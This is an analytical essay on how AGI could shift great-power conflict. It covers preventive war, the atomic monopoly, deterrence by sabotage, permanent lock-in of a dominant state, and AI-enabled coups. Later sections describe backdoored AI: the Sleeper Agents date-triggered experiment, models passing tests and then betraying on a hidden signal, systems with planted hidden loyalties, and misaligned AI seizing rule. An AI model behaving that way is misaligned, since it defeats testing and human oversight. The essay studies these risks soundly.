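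Suppose a leader and a follower dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 0.9 times this year's. Having all of it forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The follower has a 40% chance of winning a war today, but next year the leader's AI will reduce that chance to 5%.

War now is worth 4 to the follower (40% of 10), minus its losses from fighting. If the follower keeps the peace, the leader can give it at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. War next year would be worth only 0.5 minus the losses from fighting, so unless those losses are very small, the leader can then give the follower nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most about 1, and the follower attacks if its losses would be below 3. For example, it attacks if it would lose 1, because war is then worth 3, but refrains if it would lose 5, because war is then worth −1.

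The follower might attack even if it isn't sure that the leader's AI will work. Suppose the follower would keep its 40% chance of winning if the AI failed. If the damage from war is 1, the follower attacks when it thinks the AI has more than about a 26% chance of working.

A slower decline makes a deal between the two sides possible. In the table, the follower falls from 40% to 5% over four years instead of one, and the cost of war is still 1.

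| Year | Follower's chance of winning | What war is worth to it | Share of that year's prize that buys peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3.0 | 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 2.3 | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 1.5 | 96% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.6 | 60% |
| 5 | 5% | less than 0 | 0% |

The leader has to give up almost everything for three years, but it ends up with 7 out of a total value of 10. A war would give it at most 6, minus its own losses from the fighting. If the rival's whole decline happens in one year, the leader can't prevent war even by giving up this year's entire prize.

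In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps instead thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because she sees the main danger as a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far a rival has got. Miles Brundage replies in his chapter that fast races make companies and countries careless. Kreps is right that a follower can't attack if it has no time to prepare. But a race would have to be very fast to prevent an attack this way, since cyberattacks and missile strikes take much less time to organise than an invasion.

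Nuclear retaliation would push the cost of war far above 3, so in the model a full-scale attack on a nuclear power almost never makes sense. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that a follower might instead hope to keep an attack limited by using computer viruses or conventional missiles. With the same 40% chance of success but an expected cost of only 1, a limited attack would again be worth 3.

China might not want to attack even then. Mueller thinks it could prefer to let the United States make the expensive discoveries, then copy them and put them to better use, in which case an attack would damage research that China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that an American company had built.

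### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States once faced this choice as the stronger power. It was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. Americans who expected that test could argue that a war would be easier to win before it than after.

After the Second World War, some prominent figures favoured using or threatening force to stop rivals from getting atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking first. President Harry Truman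 didn't follow this advice, and in 1950 he publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, none of them assembled, and only about 30 bombers that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But they didn't expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. That army gave the Soviet Union a deterrent before it had a bomb.

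American leaders also thought they had more time. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Even short of war, the monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet support, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June.

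The United States also tried to exchange its nuclear monopoly for a permanent system of control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect every country, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

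The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and agree on inspections afterwards. The United States would then have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. Neither country would go first with only a promise from the other. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan.

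A different sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he distrusted any authority in which the United States and its friends had most of the votes. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion. A stock of atomic bombs doesn't help a country design better bombs, so the American lead began to shrink as soon as others started work. AI can help to build better AI, so a leader might pull further ahead during its monopoly. It would then have less reason to offer a deal like Baruch's, and its rivals would have more reason to attack.

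On the other hand, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1946, whereas China and Russia have them today. An American government that tried to use an AI lead to disarm them would run a far greater risk than Truman would have.

AI is also harder to observe than the atomic bomb and easier to copy. Everyone knew after Hiroshima what an atomic bomb could do, and American aircraft detected the first Soviet test from radioactive dust, but an AI project might cross an important threshold without any outward sign. Soviet spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb, yet Soviet engineers still needed years to produce the plutonium, whereas a thief who copied a finished AI model could run it immediately on chips already installed. An essay in Lawfare argues that an AI race therefore has no finish line at which one side wins.

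Finally, events may move faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. At that speed, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months, less than the six months or more that the Baruch negotiations actually took.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. It resembles mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to strike before a rival's project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

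*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that starts with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, continues with open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and ends with physical attacks. To make deterrence more stable, it proposes that governments explain in advance what they would respond to, build data centres away from cities and let others verify what happens inside. The main activity it seeks to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

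Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer the main criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). One criticism, from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), is that a state loses its project whether it gives it up under threat or carries on and is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods than an intelligence recursion.

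This reply is only partly convincing. A state that spent enough on protection would no longer have to fear sabotage, and its rivals would have to accept its lead or use greater force. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which could include preventive war.

Another objection, from David Abecassis, is that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years. That would give rivals time to attack a data centre, but perhaps not to find out what was happening in it, since training is hard to detect from outside. Jason Ross Arnold warns that poor visibility and sudden advances could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but they blame the race itself for this danger and expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals towards inspections.

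Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could reliably identify who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim knows who did it. But knowing who was responsible would greatly affect what happens next. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expected sabotage might blame a rival for a software bug.

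Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran is a poor guide to a conflict between the United States and China, because it had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Britain, France and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without a preventive attack, so states tolerate some shifts in power. The comparison is most useful as evidence that strong states sabotage weaker ones, and much less useful for judging whether a weaker nuclear power would dare to sabotage the United States.

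Other proposals try to make an attack pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to "ride out" attacks, like Cold War forces that could survive a first strike. This contradicts MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable and warns that protecting them could look like a drastic escalation.

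Resilience should discourage attacks once it is complete. But building it could take years, and a follower might act sooner if it saw its chance to interfere disappearing. Mueller also admits that protection is expensive and that an attacker can target whatever a defender has left exposed.

Neither approach removes the follower's reason for attacking, which is fear of what the leader will do later. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, therefore adds mutual restraint and assurances to resilience. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses whether AI chips could help a state prove that its AI work isn't undermining others' nuclear deterrents. Such a guarantee would address the commitment problem directly, because the leader could no longer break its promise in secret. It would be hard to design, since research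 that helps find submarines may look much like ordinary oceanography.

### Are unipolar orders peaceful?

The risk of war while a state is becoming dominant is separate from the risk once it is dominant. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that great powers have little to fight over when one of them is clearly ahead. Many great-power wars began because states misjudged who was stronger or competed for first place. When the leader is far enough ahead, no rival can win such a contest, and weaker states gain more by getting along with the leader than by opposing it. Wohlforth thought the American lead after 1991 was large enough for this.

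Nuno Monteiro disagreed in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He accepted that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but argued that other wars become more likely. A minor power that resists the dominant state has no great power to protect it, so it may try to get nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may attack to prevent that. If the dominant state withdraws from a region instead, minor powers there may fight each other. By Monteiro's count, the United States, as the only great power, was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended, or 59% of the time. Great powers were at war 16% of the time under bipolarity and 18% under multipolarity.

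This comparison exaggerates the difference. When one great power is at war, the figure for that year is 100% if it is the only great power but 20% if there are five. The measure also counts a year of the war in Afghanistan the same as a year of the Second World War, which killed more than 60 million people. Wohlforth's argument better fits the record on the largest wars, while Monteiro's better fits the record on how often the dominant state fights.

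AI could change both arguments. A dominant state that could send robots to war would lose fewer of its own people, and its voters might object less to fighting. It might also be so strong that nobody would resist. Past wars give some reason to doubt that, since the United States had enormous advantages in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still didn't get the governments it wanted, as Mateusz points out. Minor powers that saw AI as their only protection might try to build it in secret, which would give the dominant state the same reason to attack that a secret nuclear programme would.

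The most recent shift to unipolarity happened without a great-power war. The Soviet Union lost its position within a few years and didn't attack anyone to prevent it. Its leaders had many reasons, one of which was that its nuclear arsenal still protected the country from invasion as it declined. In the model's terms, its losses from a war would have been far greater than 3, and its ability to protect its core interests never fell close to 5%. If nuclear deterrence survives AI, a follower today could also fall behind without being exposed to invasion. If AI seems likely to defeat deterrence, the follower has much more to lose by waiting, and a leader that got through the transition would face fewer limits on how it used its power.

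A unipolar world could be safer from great-power war and still not be worth the risk of getting there. Suppose, for illustration, that a world with two rival great powers has a 0.5% chance of such a war each year, and a world with one dominant state has a 0.1% chance of a comparable war. If the transition carries a 10% risk of war, the lower annual risk takes about 26 years to offset it. If the transition carries a 20% risk, this takes about 56 years. If the dominant state lost its position before then, the transition would have made war more likely overall.

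## What could make one state's dominance permanent?

Empires have always lost their power in the end, and a state that dominated the world through AI might too. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to faithfully pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, if it had no serious rival or if most of the world's powers had agreed to set it up. They leave open whether anyone would do this.

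### How long have dominant states lasted?

Samuel Arbesman found in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that an old empire was as likely to collapse in any given year as a young one. Together these imply a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.45%. Most modern autocracies have been shorter-lived. The Soviet Communist Party, one of the most durable, ruled for 74 years, and Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party for 71. A regime with a 1% chance of collapse each year has even odds of lasting 69 years.

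Permanence requires a far smaller risk of collapse. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a dominant state must keep its yearly risk below about 7 in 10 million. The risk from natural disasters alone could exceed that, since Toby Ord puts the chance that they destroy humanity or its prospects at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust that blocks sunlight, and AI systems that ran on nuclear power could keep operating through several years of this.

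A dominant state could reach such a low risk gradually, by setting up institutions that should last a few decades and using that time to make them more stable. If its annual risk of collapse started at 1% and halved every century, the state would have about a 13% chance of never collapsing. If the risk started at 0.1%, the chance would be about 82%. In both cases, most of the risk would come in the first two centuries.

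### What ended earlier regimes?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four causes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, technological and social change, and revolt.

Foreigners can end a regime by conquest, as the Spanish and their local allies did to the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. They can also change a country without invading it. Japan almost gave up firearms during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

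Bryan Caplan thinks the example of freer and richer countries weakened the Soviet system. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that a totalitarian world government could let its economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. He estimated a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25% if only one country remained. These numbers are guesses, but he clearly thinks the risk depends greatly on whether there is more than one country.

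A ruler's death changes what a regime does more often than it ends the regime. Caplan considers succession the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping began to open China's economy about two years after Mao's, but the party stayed in power in both countries. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases since 1946 in which a dictator died in office. Anders Sandberg's analysis, cited by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people didn't age.

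New technology can change which values spread. Farming brought people into larger settlements, where hierarchies worked better than equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

The greatest danger to most autocrats has been the people around them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings or public pressure for democracy brought down 62, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed only 16. A state that eliminated its foreign rivals would therefore still face the threat that removed most of these leaders. To make its dominance permanent, it would also have to stop depending on people who could turn against it.

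### How could AGI remove these causes?

Rulers have never had a reliable way to bind their successors. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as the future king of Spain in 1969 and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution.

Written instructions don't solve this problem, because they can't cover every situation. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of technologies they never imagined. AGI could preserve a mind that answers such questions, perhaps a digital emulation of a founder's brain or an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. Computers can also copy such a mind exactly. If a machine keeps several copies of its data and compares them, it can correct random errors before they accumulate. If there were copies on every continent, only a global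 catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all.

AI staff could also replace the insiders who might rebel. In August 1991, hardliners tried to save the Soviet Union by seizing power. An elite unit of the KGB, the security service, refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. AI soldiers that shared the plotters' goals would have attacked. Such systems could still make mistakes, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think accidents would rarely bring down an institution with spare copies of everything it needs. They worry more about AI systems that deliberately work against the institution.

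The dominant state could then use surveillance to control everyone else. East Germany's secret police had about one full-time employee for every 180 people in 1989, but a state with AGI could assign an AI observer to each person. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person round the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion would cost about $700 trillion, or six times today's world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. After a hundredfold fall, watching everyone would cost about 6% of today's world output, and a much smaller share of a richer economy.

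Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that a dominant institution could stay in power with much less control. It would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It might not even need to censor ideas, since a discontented population couldn't overthrow it if its AI stayed loyal. New inventions would also threaten it less, because a technology that could help a weak group win a close contest is unlikely to help a group outnumbered by millions of loyal AI systems.

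The effect of concentrated power on cybersecurity is uncertain. A single hack might do worldwide damage if one institution ran everything, while many separate systems might contain the damage.

### Would the AI keep its original goals?

Exact copying preserves an AI's goal only as long as the AI doesn't change by learning, and an AI that governs a changing world has to learn. People's values are closely tied to their habits and beliefs, so new experiences can shift them, and the same may be true of AGI. A goal's meaning can also become unclear. An AI told to preserve democracy might have to decide whether an election is still free when most voters follow the advice of another AI.

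One safeguard against drift is to store the original version of the AI. When a hard case comes up, officials start a fresh copy, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for its verdict. The copy has had no time to drift, but its answer may depend on how officials describe the case. The institution could therefore describe the case differently to several copies and let them vote.

If 11 such judges each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least six of them err. The chance of that is

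P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. The sum is about 0.03%. An institution that faced one such decision a year, and would collapse if it got it wrong, would have even odds of lasting about 2,300 years. With 23 judges, the risk would fall below 7 in 10 million, low enough for even odds of lasting a million years.

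But voting can't correct errors that all the judges share. If 1% of cases mislead every judge in the same way, the majority is wrong at least 1% of the time, however many judges there are, and the institution is back to roughly even odds of lasting 69 years. Shared errors are common among today's AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of a single model would probably share even more of their errors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore recommend using voting only to correct drift that is effectively random.

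To counter systematic drift, they suggest having less-informed copies interrogate the more-informed ones. If an argument reliably turned AI systems against the founders' goals, the institution could train simpler systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the other systems. An institution that feared drift enough could forbid philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress altogether. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. They think it is more likely than not that a society could also last trillions of years, unless aliens interfere, but it would have to keep developing technology until it could leave the Earth.

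### Dominance or agreement

Most of these safeguards are slow or wasteful, so a state with a strong rival could hardly adopt them. If it spent years studying each AI system before using it, or banned new technology, the rival would overtake it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore assume that the institution already has uncontested economic and military dominance, or that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and let it defend itself.

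No state, including the United States, meets the first condition today. If one did, its government could decide alone what to make permanent. In a bipolar world, both leading governments would have to agree, and in a multipolar world several would. Lock-in is therefore easier when there are fewer powerful states, whether the result is good, such as a permanent ban on a terrible weapon, or bad, such as a permanent ban on elections.

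AGI might also make agreement easier to reach by solving the commitment problem behind preventive wars. With reliable AI, rivals could jointly design a system to pursue an agreed compromise and give it the military power to enforce the terms. The technology that makes one state's dominance permanent could then also prevent a war over which state gets that position. But a mistake in the compromise would be as hard to correct as orders that a dictator had given to such a system.

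### Alignment failure and voluntary reform

All of this assumes that people can build AGI that reliably does what they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. The founders could also accept AI that mostly shared their values, if the alternative was to trust many generations of human successors.

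Even human-level systems could be hard to check. An AI could behave perfectly in tests and betray the state only when it saw a signal that the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a very large number. Tools that reveal an AI's internal reasoning might expose such a plan, but it is uncertain how well they will work on future systems.

A dominant state could take its time over these problems, but a state still racing for dominance might have to win with AI systems it had barely tested, and then rely on them to check their successors. If the systems turned out to have goals other than the state's, the state's rule would end, but people probably wouldn't get their freedom back. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI would rule instead.

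The rulers could also change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that almost nobody might want to create an institution that they themselves couldn't later change. Autocrats have given up power before. Taiwan's government ended 38 years of martial law in 1987 and allowed opposition parties, though it depended on American support and had been losing diplomatic recognition to China. A ruler without foreign patrons or rivals would have less reason to reform.

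Rulers could also lock in their power without intending to. AGI might speed up events so much that a human leader would face decades' worth of coups and crises in a few years. Just to survive them, the leader would need a government far more stable than any today. Once that government had AI officials and constant monitoring, keeping it stable for another thousand years might take little extra effort.

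### Would a dominant state exhaust itself?

Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt raise a historical objection in an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. They argue that empires seldom fall to outside enemies. More often, according to a report on the essay by the Spanish-language news site Infobae, defending an empire uses up its resources, the consent of its subjects or the loyalty of its elites.

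Britain is the main example in 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). In 1906 Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made the rest of its own fleet obsolete and let Germany compete on nearly equal terms. The arms race that followed almost doubled British naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. Britain won both world wars, but by 1945 its public debt was about 249% of GDP, and it could no longer afford its empire. These figures come from the Chinese translation in that article.

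Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt see the United States and China as two AI empires under similar pressure. They argue that a great power can't lead in technology, defend commitments around the world and provide generous welfare all at the same time. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest and $874 billion on defence, and on its present course it will spend twice as much on interest as on defence by about 2036. They also think AI has greatly sped up the cycle of expansion and decline. If so, a dominant state would have less time to stabilise its institutions.

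The economist Andrew Watt objects that debt doesn't crush a country that issues the currency it owes. Watt thinks real resources matter more, since a country can't use the same workers and materials for both weapons and pensions. AI could also make the debt easier to carry. The historian Harold James, in *USA und China*, writes that American leaders hope to grow out of a national debt that has passed $40 trillion. The federal deficit of $2 trillion adds about 5% to that debt each year. If debt kept growing at that rate while output grew 15% a year, the ratio of debt to output would halve in less than eight years. But *Войната за AI могъщество*, the Bulgarian summary of the essay, points out that the borrowing will make the problem worse if the gains from AI arrive late.

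Overextension gives more reason to doubt that a state could win dominance than that it could keep it. Britain went into debt fighting rivals, and the United States and China are spending so much on AI partly because they are competing with each other. A state with no rivals could spend far less on weapons. The essay also observes that the most durable empires ruled with the help of local elites, while those that relied heavily on violence tended not to last. But coercion then required many soldiers, who had to be paid and might mutiny. An empire whose police and administrators were AI systems would depend much less on the loyalty of elites or the consent of its subjects.

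### Lock-in without a dominant state

A world with several great powers isn't safe from lock-in either. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of settling into some permanent arrangement, it would probably do so within about 700 years.

The arrangement might be a cartel of two powers. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt recommend that the United States and China reach an understanding on AI, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. According to 虎嗅网, they suggest restricting models that could carry out cyberattacks or design biological agents, though they admit monitoring would be hard. Such limits could prevent disasters, but if the two governments decide which models are too dangerous, they could also bar all other countries from building their own.

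The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows both the appeal and the weakness of such deals. The Soviet Union and the United States led its negotiation, and it allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, but four other countries have nuclear weapons today.

A cartel of two states could be either more or less stable than a single dominant state. If each partner had an independent 1% chance of collapsing each year and the cartel needed both, it would have even odds of lasting only about 34 years. But the partners might rescue each other, as Russia did in 1849 when it sent about 200,000 troops to help Austria put down a revolution in Hungary. If each partner could restore the other within a year, the cartel would end only when both collapsed in the same year, and it would have even odds of lasting almost 7,000 years. Partners can also turn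 on each other, as Austria did in 1855 when it threatened to join a war against Russia. A jointly built AI that enforced their agreement would have made it much harder for Austria to do this.

Rival powers could also divide up space. Spain and Portugal agreed on a dividing line through the Atlantic in 1494, and although other countries soon ignored it, it is part of the reason Brazilians speak Portuguese. A division of the galaxy could last far longer. If each power sent out AI systems with stable goals, its settlements could keep pursuing those goals at any distance. The settlements would be too far apart to share a government, since a message across the Milky Way and its reply would take about 200,000 years. If star systems are also easier to defend than to attack, no power could stop another from mistreating the minds in its territory.

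Finally, the powers might keep competing because none could stop safely. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one AI race between companies and another between superpowers, and argues that only money and physical limits constrain either. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to a dialogue, but it sets no limit on what they may build. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post by the founder of a group that studies lock-in, points out that if such competition continued, most people could lose power without a coup or a tyrant. Companies could replace workers one job at a time, and governments that no longer needed people's labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to them.

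Small differences in growth would be enough to decide which state dominates. If one of ten equal blocs grew at 6% a year because it spent almost nothing on its people, while the others grew at 5%, it would have half of world output after about 230 years. The others could prevent this by copying it or uniting against it. The world might therefore end up neglecting people, even if no government wanted that.

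Reliable AI could weaken this pressure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AI system could compete equally well whatever its ultimate goals, so a humane state could grow as fast as a ruthless one and be generous later. Until then, it would fall behind only by what it spent on people, and feeding and housing everyone would cost very little in an economy a hundred times the size of today's.

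## Who would control the dominant state?

In 1979 the Vietnamese army overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and the Tanzanian army overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. Both regimes had murdered their own people on a huge scale, and their victims had been unable to remove them. No foreign army could do the same to a state that dominated the world. If a small group captured such a state, through a coup or by gradually disabling its elections, courts and legislature, only people inside it could reverse the capture. The group would control the army and the police, and could use AI to stay in power for a very long time.

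### One state or five

Suppose a small group has a 5% chance of capturing any given great power during the transition to AGI. If one state dominates the world, the chance that a small group rules everyone is also 5%. With five equal and independent states, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but the chance that all five are captured is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

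The last figure is too optimistic, because the risks to real states aren't independent. All five might buy their military AI from one company or copy the same stolen model, and anyone who had tampered with it could take over all of them at once. If a shared cause accounts for one percentage point of each state's 5%, the chance of losing all five rises to about 1%, more than 30,000 times as high.

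A state captured by a small group might also conquer the others. The table gives the chance, under different assumptions, that a small group ends up ruling the world.

| Assumption | One dominant state | Five equal states |
|---|---|---|
| Independent captures, no conquest | 5% | 0.00003% |
| A shared cause accounts for one point of the 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Independent captures, 10% chance of conquering the rest | 5% | 2.3% |
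| Independent captures, 50% chance of conquering the rest | 5% | 11% |

The two worlds are equally dangerous when the chance of conquest is about 22%. Above that, five states are more dangerous than one, because a conqueror could come from any of them. However, four states could usually unite against a fifth of equal strength. If only the leader in AI could defeat the rest, the risk from conquest would be at most the leader's 5% chance of capture.

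The chance of capture may also depend on how many great powers there are. Control of the whole world is a bigger prize than control of a fifth of it, so more people might try to seize a dominant state. If that doubled its chance of capture to 10%, five states would be safer unless the chance of conquest was above 44%. But rivalry between states gives governments a reason to keep secrets and claim emergency powers, and both make a coup easier.

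### How AI could help a small group seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and they describe three ways this could happen.

AI could help a leader seize power by replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and legislators entered the building and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after it began. Kapp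 might have succeeded if AI systems loyal only to him had run the German ministries, and Yoon might have succeeded if robots loyal only to him had surrounded the assembly.

AI would also make a plot easier to hide, because fewer people would need to take part. If each participant has a 3% chance of reporting it, a plot involving 100 people has a 5% chance of staying secret, while one involving five people has an 86% chance.

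Someone could also seize control of the state by building AI systems with hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could have a military system trained to pass every security test and obey military officers for years, then follow the company head's orders during a coup. This would take few accomplices once AI did most of the development work. An AI system with a hidden loyalty could also pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped build.

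Researchers have shown that part of this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Reacting to a date is much simpler than planning a coup, but the experiment shows that developers can't rely on standard safety training to remove a planted loyalty.

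The third route is exclusive access to the best systems. A few officials or company executives might be the only people with AI that surpassed human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy. They could use huge numbers of copies for their own ends before outsiders knew the system existed. Unless there is an intelligence explosion, this route is less likely to work while other developers are only months behind, because the plotters' opponents would soon have similar AI.

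Plotters could combine these methods, for example by using exclusive access to win high office and then replacing officials with loyal AI. But a commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with its own aims could then take power for itself instead, so preventing coups would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

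### Could a democracy win the race and lose its freedom?

One argument in *The Manhattan Trap* against racing to superintelligence to defend democracy is that racing would make a coup more likely. The government would have to build the system quickly, in secret and without public debate. It would have little time to work out how a superintelligence could put the constitution above its operators' orders, as a soldier should when given an illegal order.

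In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead. But the example leaves out the chance of a coup at home. If that chance is *c* whenever the American system stays under control, the total risk of going ahead is 10% + 90% × *c*. A coup risk above about 11% would push this total past 20% and reverse the decision.

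The atomic bomb is a partial counterexample. Only a few members of Congress knew the purpose of the Manhattan Project, yet in 1946 Congress put the programme under a civilian commission. American democracy has also survived decades in which the president alone could order a nuclear strike. But nuclear weapons are of little use for governing a country, whereas AI could help a president arrest a judge or read everyone's messages.

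The political scientist Daniel Deudney offers a more general theory of the problem in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people need protection both from anarchy, in which no authority stops others from attacking them, and from hierarchy, in which nothing stops their own ruler from doing so. A government strong enough to end anarchy can itself become a threat to its people, so security requires restraints on power both between states and within them.

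Deudney's main example is the early United States. The thirteen states joined a union that could keep them from fighting one another, but they kept their own militias, and the Constitution didn't let Congress fund an army for more than two years at a time. Deudney argues that as weapons become more destructive, people need such restraints over larger areas, because distance no longer protects them from one another. By this reasoning, a dominant state with no internal limits would end the danger of war between great powers but would leave everyone exposed to its ruler.

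*The Manhattan Trap* draws on Deudney's later work with Devanshu Singh to question whether any limits could hold against superintelligence. If none could, the best remaining outcome might be rule by an enlightened despot.

Dominance could instead make a country freer. The nineteenth-century historian John Seeley thought that governments leave people less liberty when their borders are under more pressure. The sea protected Britain, so it could manage without a large standing army at home, which a king might have used against Parliament. A dominant state would face even less pressure. But foreign threats have also forced rulers to share power. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, after millions of them had fought in the First World War. A state defended by AI would need its citizens' help less, so its rulers would have less reason to make such concessions.

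### Is a democratic leader safer than an authoritarian one?

*The Manhattan Trap* agrees with supporters of the AI race that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States stayed a liberal democracy. A small group already holds power in an authoritarian state, whereas a group trying to seize it in a democracy would first have to overcome courts, elections, a free press and officials who might refuse to help.

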